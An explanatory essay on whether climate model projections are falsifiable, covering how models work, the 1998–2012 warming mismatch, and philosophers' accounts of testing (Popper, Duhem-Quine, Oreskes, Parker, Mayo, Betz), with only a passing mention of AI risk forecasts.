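# Are climate projections unfalsifiable? The charge, the philosophers' answers, and whether they apply to AI risk

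## What a climate projection says and how it could be tested

A climate projection describes how the Earth's climate would change if the things that drive it, above all the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, followed a specified path. Scientists make projections with climate models, which are computer programs that calculate the behaviour of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice from physical equations and approximations. Governments use the results to set emissions targets and to plan for floods and heat. Some critics object that no observation could contradict a climate model, and that its projections are therefore not science. Critics have made the same objection to forecasts of danger from artificial intelligence (AI). Judging the objection requires knowing what scientists claim when they make a projection, and what would show the claim to be wrong.

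### What a climate model calculates

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one place and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* gives the example of 12 °C and 65% humidity in central London at 2 pm on 1 January 2015. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines climate as the statistics of weather over a long period, conventionally 30 years. The IPCC is the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Philosophers still disagree about how to define climate, but under any of the usual definitions, a single hot summer is weather rather than climate.

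The simplest climate models, which fit on a sheet of paper, treat the whole planet as one point and balance incoming sunlight against outgoing heat. The models behind most projections are far larger, sometimes more than a million lines of code. They divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid of cells, each roughly 100 to 150 km across in the models of around 2020. The program stores quantities such as temperature, pressure, wind and moisture for each cell. Using equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, it calculates how much air, heat and water will pass into the neighbouring cells over the next 10 to 30 minutes, then updates every cell and repeats the calculation. Simulating a century at 30 minutes a step takes about 1.75 million steps, which take a supercomputer weeks or months to run.

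A typical cloud is much smaller than a grid cell, so the model's equations cannot produce it. Modellers instead use a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the net effect of all the clouds in a cell from quantities the model does have, such as the cell's temperature and humidity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* likens this work to engineering, because the formula comes partly from physical theory and partly from observations. Modellers also tune the model, adjusting uncertain settings until its output fits chosen observations. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, so two defensible cloud formulas can give noticeably different amounts of warming. Doubts about a model mostly concern its approximations rather than conservation of energy, which is not in dispute.

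### From a model to a projection

A projection needs two inputs besides the model. One is a forcing path, which sets out how forcings change from year to year. A forcing is a change imposed on the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide is a positive forcing, while the particles a volcano throws into the upper atmosphere are a negative one because they reflect sunlight.

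The other input is a starting state. Modellers usually run the model under fixed conditions until its parts come into balance, then start the projection from the resulting representative state rather than from the measured condition of the real ocean and atmosphere. The simulations of recent history in the IPCC's *Evaluation of Climate Models*, a chapter of the panel's 2013 assessment, typically begin this way in about 1850. Modellers therefore don't expect El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature every few years, to occur in the same years in the simulation as in the world.

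How much a model warms for a given forcing depends on its climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Only part of this warming appears within a few decades, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. In the large models, climate sensitivity results from the physics and the parameterisations together; modellers don't enter it directly.

A climate projection is an estimate of roughly how much the climate will warm if forcing follows a given path. Makers of projections do not claim that any given path will come about. The IPCC glossary uses the word "prediction" only for an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular state. If a projection assumes heavy coal use, but the world burns much less coal and temperatures rise less than projected, the projection has not failed, because the coal use it assumed did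 not occur.

Scientists can test a projection even if the forcings it assumed turn out to be wrong, because they measure the actual greenhouse gas concentrations, solar output and volcanic particles. They can rerun the same model with those measurements and compare the results with observed temperatures. Without the measurements, nobody could tell whether a projection failed because of the assumed forcings or because of the model.

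### Why a single cool decade may not count against a model

The climate system is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two simulations have different weather. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the temperature on a given afternoon in 2050, but it does not prevent predictions of climate statistics, for much the same reason that a Londoner who cannot forecast the weather for next 10 July can still be sure that July will be warmer than January.

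Chaos does affect single decades, though. Heat moves irregularly between the surface and the deeper ocean, so global temperature rises and falls even when the forcing is constant. Scientists call this internal variability. When modellers run one model many times on the same forcing path, starting each run from a slightly different state, the amount of warming in a given decade differs between runs. If the average is 0.2 °C per decade and single decades range from, say, zero to 0.4 °C, a decade with 0.1 °C of warming is unremarkable. Easterling and Wehner (2009), in *Is the climate warming or cooling?*, found periods of no warming or even cooling both in the previous 34 years of observations and in simulations with rising greenhouse gases. They concluded that a decade or two of flat or slightly falling temperatures is likely at some point this century, within a longer warming trend.

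The 2013 IPCC chapter set 114 simulations against a British temperature record, HadCRUT4, over three periods:

| Period | Observed trend, °C a decade | Average of simulations, °C a decade | Where the observations fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1998 | 0.26 | 0.16 | above 93 of the 114 simulations |
| 1998–2012 | 0.04 | 0.21 | below 111 of the 114 simulations |
| 1951–2012 | 0.11 | 0.13 | within 0.02 of the average |

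The simulations warmed too little in one 15-year period and too much in the next. A very strong El Niño in 1998 raised observed temperatures at the end of the first period and the start of the second. Such swings largely cancel over 62 years. The mismatch in the second period is still troubling, because observed warming was lower than in 111 of 114 simulations, and chance alone would produce a result that low about once in 40 tries. A critic who measures from the El Niño year is choosing an unusual starting point, but the IPCC did not attribute the mismatch to chance alone.

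The size of internal variability is also hard to estimate. Thermometer records are short, and forcing was changing throughout them, so scientists take many of their estimates from long model runs under constant forcing. These estimates differ considerably between models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is potentially circular, because the models help set the margin of error that scientists then use to judge them. If the margin were wide enough, no decade of observations could count against any model. Traces of past climates, such as those in tree rings and ice cores, offer a partial check from outside the models.

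### Popper's criterion and the Duhem–Quine problem

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that a claim belongs to science only if some possible observation would contradict it. He reasoned that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. Einstein's theory of gravity met Popper's standard because astronomers at the eclipse of 1919 might have found that the sun did not bend starlight by the amount he had calculated. Popper thought psychoanalysis failed it because its followers could explain any behaviour. He also saw that claims about probability are harder to refute. No run of heads strictly contradicts the statement that a coin is fair, so scientists have to adopt a rule that a sufficiently improbable result counts as a refutation if it keeps recurring.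 Climate projections need a rule of this kind because of internal variability, and since there is only one Earth to observe, a longer record has to take the place of repeated trials.

A second problem applies even where no probabilities are involved. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction out of a theory *T*, one needs auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, about the instruments, for instance, or the surrounding conditions. The inference then runs:

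(*T* and *A*₁ and *A*₂) implies *O*; *O* is false; therefore at least one of *T*, *A*₁ and *A*₂ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951, so it is now called the Duhem-Quine thesis. Astronomy provides two examples. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for a planet near the sun, but there was none, and Newton's theory was at fault. Astronomers reasoned the same way both times, and only further observation showed where the error lay.

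### A projection of 0.2 °C and an observation of 0.1 °C

Suppose a model projects 0.2 °C of warming a decade on a stated forcing path, but the measured warming is 0.1 °C. The difference could be due to the model, the forcing path, internal variability or the thermometers. The gap was larger in 1998–2012, and the IPCC chapter on that period shows what evidence scientists can use to test each explanation.

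**The model's climate sensitivity may be too high**, perhaps because of a poor cloud formula. The model would then warm too much even on the correct forcing path, from many starting states and over long periods. The IPCC found signs that some models did respond too strongly, drawing on studies that compared simulated responses to greenhouse gases and other human influences with the observed record. It advised cutting near-term projections by about 10%. In the example, that lowers 0.2 °C to 0.18 °C, which leaves most of the gap. The IPCC also judged the cut too small to explain what had happened since 1998. Finding the faulty component is harder still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lenhard and Winsberg think it is largely impossible in programs whose parts modellers have adjusted to suit one another, while other authors point to errors that scientists have traced.

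The **forcing path** may have left out a dimming of the sun or volcanic eruptions. Independent measurements can show this, and a new run with the corrected path shows how much it matters. The IPCC estimated that forcing grew by 0.22 watts per square metre a decade in 1998–2011, compared with 0.31 in 1951–2011. The slowdown came mainly from small eruptions and a weak phase of the solar cycle, and the IPCC estimated that it reduced warming by about 0.05 °C a decade. Leaving a drop of that size out of a model would account for half of the missing 0.1 °C. But the drop explained why the world had warmed more slowly, not why the models had overshot. The models did lack some of the volcanic and solar changes, yet their total forcing grew slightly more slowly than in the IPCC's best estimate. The IPCC had low confidence in this comparison because the effect of airborne particles on clouds is so poorly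 known.

Internal variability can slow surface warming while the planet as a whole keeps gaining heat, as when the ocean temporarily carries more heat downwards. If that happened, ocean temperatures and sea level should have kept rising. Sea level rose almost as fast between 1998 and 2012 as before, which is evidence against the idea that global warming had stopped. It is weaker evidence that variability caused the mismatch between projected and observed surface warming, because ocean measurements were too sparse to show whether the deeper water had taken up extra heat.

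Another check is to start the model from the observed state of the ocean, so that its fluctuations start in step with the real ones. Forecasts started this way in the late 1990s and early 2000s were 0.05 to 0.1 °C cooler for their first few years than forecasts without this step. This brought them closer to the observed temperatures, though part of the improvement may have come from cancelling a model error. The best check is to wait, because fluctuations average out over time while the error from an excessive sensitivity remains. The IPCC stated in 2013, with high confidence, that most 15-year trends in the near future would be larger than the 1998–2012 trend unless a major volcano erupted. Global temperature has risen sharply since 2014, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

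No instrument measures global temperature directly, so research teams estimate it from around a billion local readings, as Parker (2024) describes in *Climate Science*. They correct for new instruments, stations that moved, towns that grew around stations, and changes in the buckets sailors used to collect sea water. They then convert each reading into a departure from the local average, so a thermometer that always reads 1 °C too high doesn't distort the trend, but one that drifts can create a false trend. Some teams leave regions without data blank, while others estimate their temperatures from neighbouring regions. If a blank region is warming faster than the rest, the estimated global trend is too low.

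Comparing datasets from separate teams exposes errors of this kind. So does averaging the model's output only over places that have readings, as the IPCC did. Blaming the data can be a legitimate way to defend a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that more than one conflict between models and data has been resolved largely in the models' favour.

Several of these faults can operate at once, and it is hard to determine how much each contributes. The IPCC concluded, with only medium confidence, that internal variability accounted for a substantial part of the 1998–2012 mismatch, with possible contributions from forcing errors and from models that responded too strongly. In a November 2014 manuscript, the climate scientists Marotzke and Forster called the relative sizes of these contributions "poorly known".

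A defence of a model is more convincing when its author has said in advance what should happen next. *Cross-Chapter Box 3.1, Figure 1* in the IPCC's 2021 report shows the spread of simulated 15-year trends for 2012–2026 as well as for 1998–2012. The later period ends this December, after which anyone can compare the measured trend with a range the IPCC published five years earlier.

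## The charge that nothing could contradict a climate model

In *The Consistent-With Game*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2008) asked climate scientists, "What behavior of the climate system would contradict models of global warming?" He wanted to know which variables, and over what period. He was responding to RealClimate, a blog that climate scientists write for the public, where Weart (2008), a historian of science, had just argued that a cold Antarctica does not contradict the theory of global warming. Pielke objected that posts there had by then called nearly everything "consistent with" the models, including every possible eight-year temperature trend, almost any trend in the tropics and a wide range of storm behaviour. He said he had asked his question many times and never had an answer.

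Pielke described himself as an advocate of strong action on climate, both to cut emissions and to adapt to warming. He worried that if politicians came to believe that models could not be wrong, scientists would lose credibility the first time a model was wrong.

He quoted two replies from RealClimate's readers. One told him to become a climate modeller or listen to the people who are, unless he had strong reason to doubt their competence. This reply doesn't answer his question. The other reader called the question too broad and compared it to asking how one would falsify the theory of evolution. This reader wrote that a theory that explains so many things is hard to refute as a whole, though one can test pieces of it. This is a better reply, but it doesn't name a piece or the result that would refute it.

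### The answers Pielke did not quote

Other readers did name observations. In the comments under Weart's essay, one of them listed results that would contradict the models:

- a cooling lower atmosphere under a warming stratosphere (greenhouse warming should produce the reverse)
- cooling ocean water at a depth of about 1,000 metres
- a fall in sea level as the water contracts
- mountain glaciers back at their pre-1950 size
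- colder permafrost
- plants and animals moving towards the equator

The list has variables but no amounts, and its author said only that the time scales would differ.

Another reader proposed numerical thresholds, borrowing a method that factories use to detect faults. Global temperature varied by about 0.1 °C from year to year, so a year 0.3 °C below the 15-year average would be three standard deviations below it, which happens by chance less than 0.3% of the time. Seven successive years of falling temperature while greenhouse gases rose would be about as improbable. Either event, after allowing for any volcanic eruption, should prompt a search for the cause. The search might find no fault in the model, but the reader had stated in advance what would prompt it.

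David Benson and Pat Cassen wrote to Pielke, complaining that he had ignored these more specific replies. Mark Bahner, an environmental engineer who shared Pielke's doubts, answered that the scientists who run RealClimate should at least have said which of their readers' answers they accepted. I think both complaints were fair, because Pielke's selection made his opponents seem to have less to say than they did, and a stranger's comment does not commit a modeller to anything.

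The Antarctic example is a mixed case. Weart showed that modellers had expected a cold Antarctica. In a simulation that Kirk Bryan, Syukuro Manabe and colleagues published in 1988, the sea surface around Antarctica cooled slightly over 50 years, because the ocean there mixes to great depth and spreads the heat through more water. Nobody invented this explanation to rescue the models from an awkward measurement. But the 1988 result was about the sea. One reader pointed out that in the models of 2008 the Antarctic continent warmed about as much as other southern land, and attributed the cooling of its interior to changes in the winds around the pole. After a later paper led by Eric Steig reported that Antarctica was warming, *Climate Scientists Blow Hot and Cold*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, repeated the complaint, noting that RealClimate had been untroubled by cooling. "A cold Antarctica"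 covers both the ocean and the land, and a claim that specified the variable, the place and the period, as Pielke had asked, would have left much less to dispute.

### Two arguments that climate modelling falls outside normal science

Two German physicists, Gerlich and Tscheuschner (2007), made a far more sweeping accusation in *Falsification Of The Atmospheric CO2 Greenhouse Effects Within The Frame Of Physics*. They took up the demarcation problem, the question of how to tell science from pseudoscience. They listed twelve criteria that a theory in the exact sciences should meet, including falsifiability and testability, and concluded that claims about carbon dioxide warming drawn from computer simulations lie "outside any science".

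Their first reason was that the equations for the atmosphere are too hard to solve, and that a coarse grid replaces them with a different problem that has no predictive value. They also called the IPCC's use of scenarios pseudo-scientific, because the panel itself says that any single emissions path is highly uncertain. And they dismissed modellers' adjustments as curve fitting, citing John von Neumann's joke that he could describe an elephant with four free parameters and make it fly with a fifth. Even if the argument about the grid were right, it would show that the models are inaccurate, not that they are untestable, since comparison with observations could reveal the inaccuracy.

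According to the same paper, the greenhouse effect is physically impossible because cold air cannot heat warmer ground without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. Joshua Halpern and five co-authors published a rebuttal in the same journal in 2010. They replied that the second law restricts the net flow of heat, which still runs from warm to cold because the ground radiates more energy up to the air than the air radiates back.

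Lucarini (2002) made a more careful case in *Towards a definition of climate science*, arguing that the usual "Galilean" criteria for validating a theory cannot apply to climate science because it has no laboratory. Modellers can test a model only against imprecise records of the past, and natural variability makes it harder to tell whether the model has passed. Passing does not guarantee good projections, but failing does show that the model is not working properly, so observations can count against a model even on Lucarini's account. He also denied that any of this makes climate science bad science.

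Lucarini's remedy was to state results as probabilities. In 2001 the IPCC had projected 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming between 1990 and 2100 without saying how likely any part of that range was. He preferred an estimate by Wigley and Raper from the same year, which gave a median of 3.1 °C and a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9 °C. If a forecaster gives 90% ranges, the outcome should fall outside them about one time in ten, which others can check over many forecasts.

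### Why a model that nobody can verify may still be refutable

Critics of climate models often cite *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). Its thesis is that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of demonstrating that it is true. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where everything relevant is fixed and known. Models of groundwater or climate rely on input data that are always incomplete and auxiliary assumptions that may be wrong.

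Agreement with observations doesn't prove a model correct. Suppose I say I will stay home and work if it rains tomorrow, and you find me at home working. You can't conclude that it is raining, since I might have stayed in anyway. Similarly, a wrong model can give the right answer, for instance because two of its errors cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues allow that successful tests make a model more probable, especially if they are many and varied, but no number of them can prove it.

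Oreskes and colleagues make a different claim from Pielke's. They hold that observations can never prove a model true, but they explicitly reject the idea that observations can never prove one false, which is the charge of unfalsifiability. If a model fails to reproduce the data, they write, we know it is faulty in some way, even if we can't tell where. They also hold that no scientific hypothesis can be proven true, so their argument cannot be used to single out climate models as unscientific.

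Oreskes and colleagues' doubts about prediction are harder to dismiss. In five reviewed studies that compared groundwater models' forecasts with later events, none of the forecasts was accurate, although some of the models had matched past data well. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that models are mainly useful for guiding further research. Pielke held a similar view of climate models.

### Five complaints inside the charge

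People who call climate models unfalsifiable may have any of five complaints in mind:

1. **Wide ranges.** Almost any outcome falls within the spread of the simulations. This was Pielke's main point.
2. **Conditional projections.** Scientists say what will happen if emissions follow a given path, but not which path they expect. Bahner protested that nobody could tell from the IPCC's 2007 report whether the panel gave warming above 6.4 °C a 0.1% chance or a 99% chance.
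3. **Tuning.** Modellers adjust settings until the output fits, as in the joke about the elephant.
4. **Distant dates.** Nobody can check a claim about 2100 for more than seventy years.
5. **Repair after failure.** When a model disagrees with the data, modellers change it. Benson, who was defending the models, conceded that this makes them "a moving target".

Logic alone disposes of a good part of the complaints about wide ranges and conditional projections.

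### Wide ranges make weak claims

Suppose one model predicts that the next decade's warming will be between 0 and 0.4 °C, and another predicts between 0.15 and 0.25 °C, with every value in each range equally likely. A measured warming of 0.2 °C would be consistent with both models, but it would favour the second by four to one because its range is a quarter as wide. A measurement of 0.05 °C would refute only the second model, and a cooling of 0.1 °C would refute both. The first model is therefore harder to refute and gains less support when it is right, but it can still be refuted. One of Pielke's readers argued against the modellers that "not inconsistent with" does not mean "likely", so anyone who uses the phrase should also say how probable the observation was.

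The spread of real simulations also rules out some outcomes. In May 2008, RealClimate (2008) examined a forecast by Keenlyside and colleagues in which the averages for 2001–2010 and 2006–2015 were both cooler than the average for 1995–2004. Only one of the IPCC's simulations showed a cooler average for 2001–2010, and none did for 2006–2015. Anyone could therefore have known in 2008 that a cooler 2006–2015 would fall outside all of those simulations.

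A more explicit condition appeared the next year. *NOAA Explains Global Temperature* (Pielke 2009) quoted an analysis of ten simulations with long-term warming of 0.15 to 0.25 °C a decade. With the effect of El Niño removed, the simulations still allowed a flat decade, but they ruled out, at the 95% level, a zero trend lasting 15 years or more. This condition specified a variable, an amount and a period, as Pielke had requested. The observed trend of 0.04 °C a decade for 1998–2012 came close to the limit, though that figure still includes the effect of the 1998 El Niño, which lowered the trend.

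Even a wide range can settle the question people care about. In *Climate Science & Falsifiability*, Lawson, a retired doctor and environmental activist rather than a philosopher of science, applied Popper's criterion to the sceptics. He put the mainstream estimate of climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C and the traditional sceptics' estimate at 0.5 to 1 °C, and argued that measurements of clouds, water vapour and ice had refuted the sceptics. Whether or not he is right, the two ranges don't overlap, so evidence for a sensitivity of 0.7 °C would have refuted the mainstream estimate.

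Some critics have claimed that observations already contradict the models. In 2009 the newspaper columnist George Will wrote that no model could explain recent temperatures. RealClimate (2009) replied that some simulations contain short-term trends like the observed one, which was 0.06 ± 0.14 °C per decade for 1998–2009. The climate scientist John Christy wrote to Pielke that his own test of tropical temperatures had falsified a modelling hypothesis. Will and Christy may have been wrong, but their objections make sense only if observations can contradict a model.

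### Conditional claims become testable when the condition is known

Scientists can rerun a model with the forcings that did occur, which the complaint about conditional projections overlooks. RealClimate (2008) explained how to check an old projection by likening the projection to a warning that a pedestrian who steps into the road will be hit by a truck. The first step is to compare the assumed forcings with the real ones, which is like checking whether the pedestrian stepped off the kerb. The second is to account for the uncertainty that remains once the forcing is known, since the truck may swerve. The third is to make sure that the model and the measurements refer to the same quantity.

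Bahner was right that the IPCC had not forecast how much the world would actually warm, so there was no such forecast to refute. The conditional claims are still testable, and they are the ones a government needs when choosing an emissions path.

### Tuning, distant dates and repair

The other three complaints need evidence as well as logic. Matching the data used to tune a model does not test it, but a tuned model can still fail on other data. Oreskes and colleagues describe how easily modellers can lose this test. Hydrologists would adjust a model to one half of their data, check it against the other half, find that it usually failed, and adjust it again, which made the second half part of the tuning data. Finding out how far climate modellers do the same requires evidence about their practice.

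A model that runs to 2100 also produces results for earlier years, which people can check. But if a model does well for twenty years, it doesn't follow that it will do well for a hundred. Oreskes and colleagues warn that an input error too small to notice over the period of the records can grow large over a longer one.

RealClimate's main defence of modelling, *Is Climate Modelling Science?* (Schmidt 2005), centres on how scientists fix mismatches between models and data. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, was answering a newspaper quotation that had called climate modelling unscientific. He described how modellers compare their output with average climate, the seasons, volcanic eruptions and the last ice age. He considered a model validated if it was "good enough to be useful", a standard close to what philosophers call adequacy for purpose. When output and data disagree, he wrote,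 scientists re-examine both. They sometimes improve the model, as when they added the response of ozone to changes in the sun, or find that the data were wrong, as happened with estimates of tropical sea temperatures in the ice age.

Schmidt added that every improved match gives scientists a little more confidence in the projections. That overstates the case if modellers have only fitted the model to the data that exposed its fault. In his best example, they could not have done so, because Hansen and colleagues predicted a cooling of about 0.5 °C after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, before anyone had measured it. But neither Schmidt nor anyone else in these exchanges said how many failed repairs would lead modellers to abandon a model. Oreskes and colleagues noted in 1994 that philosophers were still debating when further modification stops being acceptable.

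Sharon Friedman, a scientist who commented under Pielke's post, suggested that funding agencies require a test of each model at least every five years. A panel of policymakers would choose the key predictions to test, and independent reviewers would check the results. A public website would list them, so failures would stay on record even if modellers went on repairing their models.

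## What philosophers say is being tested

Every climate model is false in some details, including its cloud formulas, and modellers know this. The claim that a climate model truly describes the Earth can therefore already be refuted, but modellers don't make that claim. A useful test needs a claim that could turn out to be true or false.

Philosophers have made four main proposals. Wendy Parker holds that scientists should test whether a model is good enough to answer a particular question. Gregor Betz holds that models only suggest what might happen, and that scientists should discard the possibilities they can refute. Bayesian confirmation and severe testing are accounts of how strongly a passed test supports a hypothesis, and either can be combined with Parker's view. The four proposals lead to different verdicts on the same hypothesis, for example that a model's projection of warming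 by 2100 is accurate to within 0.5 °C for a stated forcing path.

### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued in *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009), a pair of papers by her and Parker, that a climate model becomes more probable each time it matches another kind of observation. Parker replied in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) that a match cannot confirm the model itself, but might confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

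The change affects which results people trust. If a good match counts in favor of the whole model, people will also rely on its other results, including those distorted by its simplifications. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives this as a reason to assess each use separately. Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, suggested that the change would help prevent a common problem she called "confidence creep".

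Parker defines adequacy both for a single use and for a type of use. A model is adequate in a single use if its user achieves the purpose, even if the user would usually fail. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. One of her examples is a storm surge model for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who want to know whether the sea will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The same model could be inadequate for less skilled users or with poorer starting data, so the hypothesis has to specify who uses the model and how.

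Hurricanes recur, so forecasters can test the storm-surge model directly by counting how often it is right. Climate scientists cannot do this for 2100. At most one forcing path will come about, and a single success could be luck. They have to test indirectly, by examining how the model performs in other circumstances, such as those of the twentieth century. The inference then runs:

1. If the model were adequate for the purpose, its output for the test period would match the observations to within a certain margin.
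2. The output does match to within that margin (or it doesn't).
3. Therefore the match supports the hypothesis of adequacy (or the mismatch counts against it).

Step 1 needs its own argument. Parker draws a comparison with a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Engineers can test the model on other materials in other places, but if the test sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success at those sites gives only weak support for the model's predictions at the reactor.

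Two hypothetical climate models show what can go wrong. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and airborne particles from burning fuel cool it. Both effects are weak in one model and strong in the other.

| | Cool model, °C | Hot model, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse warming so far | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Cooling from particles so far | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Net warming so far (observed: 1.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warming by 2100, if greenhouse warming doubles and the particles disappear | 2.4 | 3.6 |

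Both models match the past perfectly. If the cool model is accurate to within 0.5 °C, warming by 2100 will be between 1.9 and 2.9 °C. If the hot model is that accurate, warming will be between 3.1 and 4.1 °C. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one model is inadequate, and the match with the past cannot show which.

For the match to count as support, scientists need to argue that the model reached 1.0 °C for roughly the right reasons, and that nothing in a warmer world, such as a change in clouds, will make its formulas fail. Parker argues more generally that a predictive model may be adequate because all its errors are small, or because large errors reliably cancel. Until scientists decide which they are claiming, they can't say how well each part of the model should fit the data. A poor fit in one component is also ambiguous, because a large error there does no harm if another component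 always offsets it.

Scientists can reject some hypotheses of adequacy without running a test. Parker's example is the hypothesis that a climate model whose ocean has no currents is adequate for studying how ocean currents will change. The 0.5 °C hypothesis is much harder to settle. The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that scientists often use climate models to decide which matches with past climate would count as evidence for a climate model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers this question-begging. Parker grants that it often remains unclear whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change to within a set margin.

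### Degrees of confirmation instead of refutation

Popper thought that passing a test never makes a theory more probable. Bayesians disagree. They treat support as a matter of degree and calculate it with a theorem named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*, the theorem gives:

odds on *H* after *E* = odds on *H* before × (probability of *E* if *H* is true ÷ probability of *E* if *H* is false)

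The theorem is of little use if *H* is "this model is true". Modellers already give that claim a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Nearing and Gupta (2017), in *Information vs. Uncertainty as the Foundation for a Science of Environmental Modeling*, point out that Bayesian updating is sure to settle on the true model only if it is among the candidates, which they think never happens in practice. Instead of assigning probabilities to models, they would measure whether the observations contain information that could improve the model.

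A less drastic remedy is to let *H* be the hypothesis that a model is adequate, which can be true even if the model is false. Suppose a scientist initially gives the cool model a 50% chance of being adequate, meaning within 0.5 °C in 2100. She thinks an adequate model would have a 90% chance of matching the twentieth century and an inadequate one a 60% chance, because errors like the hot model's can cancel. If the model matches, the odds that it is adequate rise from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. If it fails to match, she multiplies the odds by 10%/40%, and the probability falls to 20%.

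An observation can make a hypothesis more probable only if its absence would have made the hypothesis less probable. So anyone who holds that nothing could count against a projection must accept that nothing could count in its favour either. This is the Bayesian counterpart of Popper's criterion, and it is useful against a modeller who claims credit for successes and explains away every failure.

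The weak point is the source of the 90% and the 60%. There are no established figures for how often inadequate climate models match the past, so scientists have to estimate it, and two careful people may disagree. Parker notes that writers on climate models tend to reason in a roughly Bayesian way without calculating the probabilities. The IPCC does something similar. Its 2013 report judged it likely, meaning a probability above 66%, that the real temperature change on a given path would fall within the range containing the middle 90% of the models' projections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mixture of model results, background knowledge and expert judgment.

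### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard. She holds that passing a test is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis would probably have failed the test had it been false, and she calls such a test severe. Mayo doesn't assign a probability to the hypothesis, so she needs no starting figure of 50%. Parker suggested in 2008 that modellers could evaluate simulations by this standard.

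In the example, an inadequate model had a 60% chance of matching the twentieth century. A Bayesian becomes slightly more confident in the model after the match, but a severe tester says there is still no good evidence that it is adequate. Several weak tests can add up to a severe one. If five tests each let through 60% of inadequate models, independently of one another, only about 8% would pass all five. But the tests are independent only if they catch different faults. No test that used only net warming over a period when the two effects grew in step would catch the hot model's errors.

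Joel Katzav proposed applying the standard to climate predictions in *Should we assess climate model predictions in light of severe tests?* (2011). He would grade a prediction by how well it, or the model that produced it, had withstood severe tests. Such a test might require data that bear on the model's suitability for that prediction and are unlikely in light of the ensemble, so a success that the ensemble had made likely would count for little. Katzav added, in a passage quoted in the climate blog post *Insights from Karl Popper* (2016), that the method would give no credit for matching data that modellers had fitted the model to. He thought this would be new in climate science and useful to policymakers who worry that such matches are a poor guide to accuracy on fresh data.

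Two years later Katzav turned to a claim about the past, that human influence caused more than half of the warming since 1950. In its 2013 report, the IPCC called this extremely likely, with a probability above 95%. Katzav argued that the claim had not passed a severe test, even given the variety of the evidence. One of his reasons was that scientists had not sufficiently probed the uncertainty about internal variability. If natural fluctuations are larger than in the models, they could have produced much of the warming, and scientists might still have attributed it to people.

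The philosopher Corey Dethier has answered Katzav with more recent research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dethier argues that estimates of the human share change little even if the estimates of internal variability contain significant errors. If he is right, the error that concerned Katzav could not easily have produced a false pass, though Katzav also had other reasons for doubt.

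In her 2024 book *Climate Science*, Parker argues that even by Mayo's standard of severe testing, there is good evidence that the Earth has warmed significantly since the late nineteenth century. The 0.5 °C hypothesis is much less well supported by that standard, because a model could go wrong only when the planet is 2 °C warmer, and no comparison with the thermometer record would have revealed the error. Evidence from warmer periods in the distant past could help, if it is precise enough to distinguish an error of 0.4 °C from one of 0.8 °C.

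### Models as sources of possibilities

Betz starts from the fact that scientists have several climate models and the evidence does not single one out. In *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (2009), he concludes that a simulation result shows only what is possibly true of the climate. Scientists then need a rule for deciding which possibilities to report to governments.

On her blog, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2010) summarises Betz's contrast between two rules for reporting possible futures. Under modal inductivism, scientists report a possible future only if they can derive it from what they know. Under modal falsificationism, they report any future that someone can construct, unless it conflicts with what they know. If no model gives 6 °C of warming by 2100, a modal inductivist leaves 6 °C out of the range, while a modal falsificationist keeps it in until somebody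 shows that it conflicts with the physics or the record of past climates.

Betz believed that the IPCC's third report (2001) had implicitly followed modal inductivism, a method he considered severely flawed. His own method had an awkward result: the range of scenarios had no firm upper limit, because climate science could not find a robust upper bound on future warming. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), he took this as a reason to cut carbon dioxide emissions even more drastically than governments were then being urged to, rather than as an objection to his method.

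Modal falsificationism does not test whether the cool model is accurate to 0.5 °C. It treats 2.4 °C as a possible outcome, along with 3.6 °C and perhaps 6 °C. Even if the world had warmed by 2.4 °C by 2100, that would not show that 6 °C had been impossible. Only a conflict with existing knowledge can rule out an outcome, so Betz would give Pielke's question a weaker answer than Parker would.

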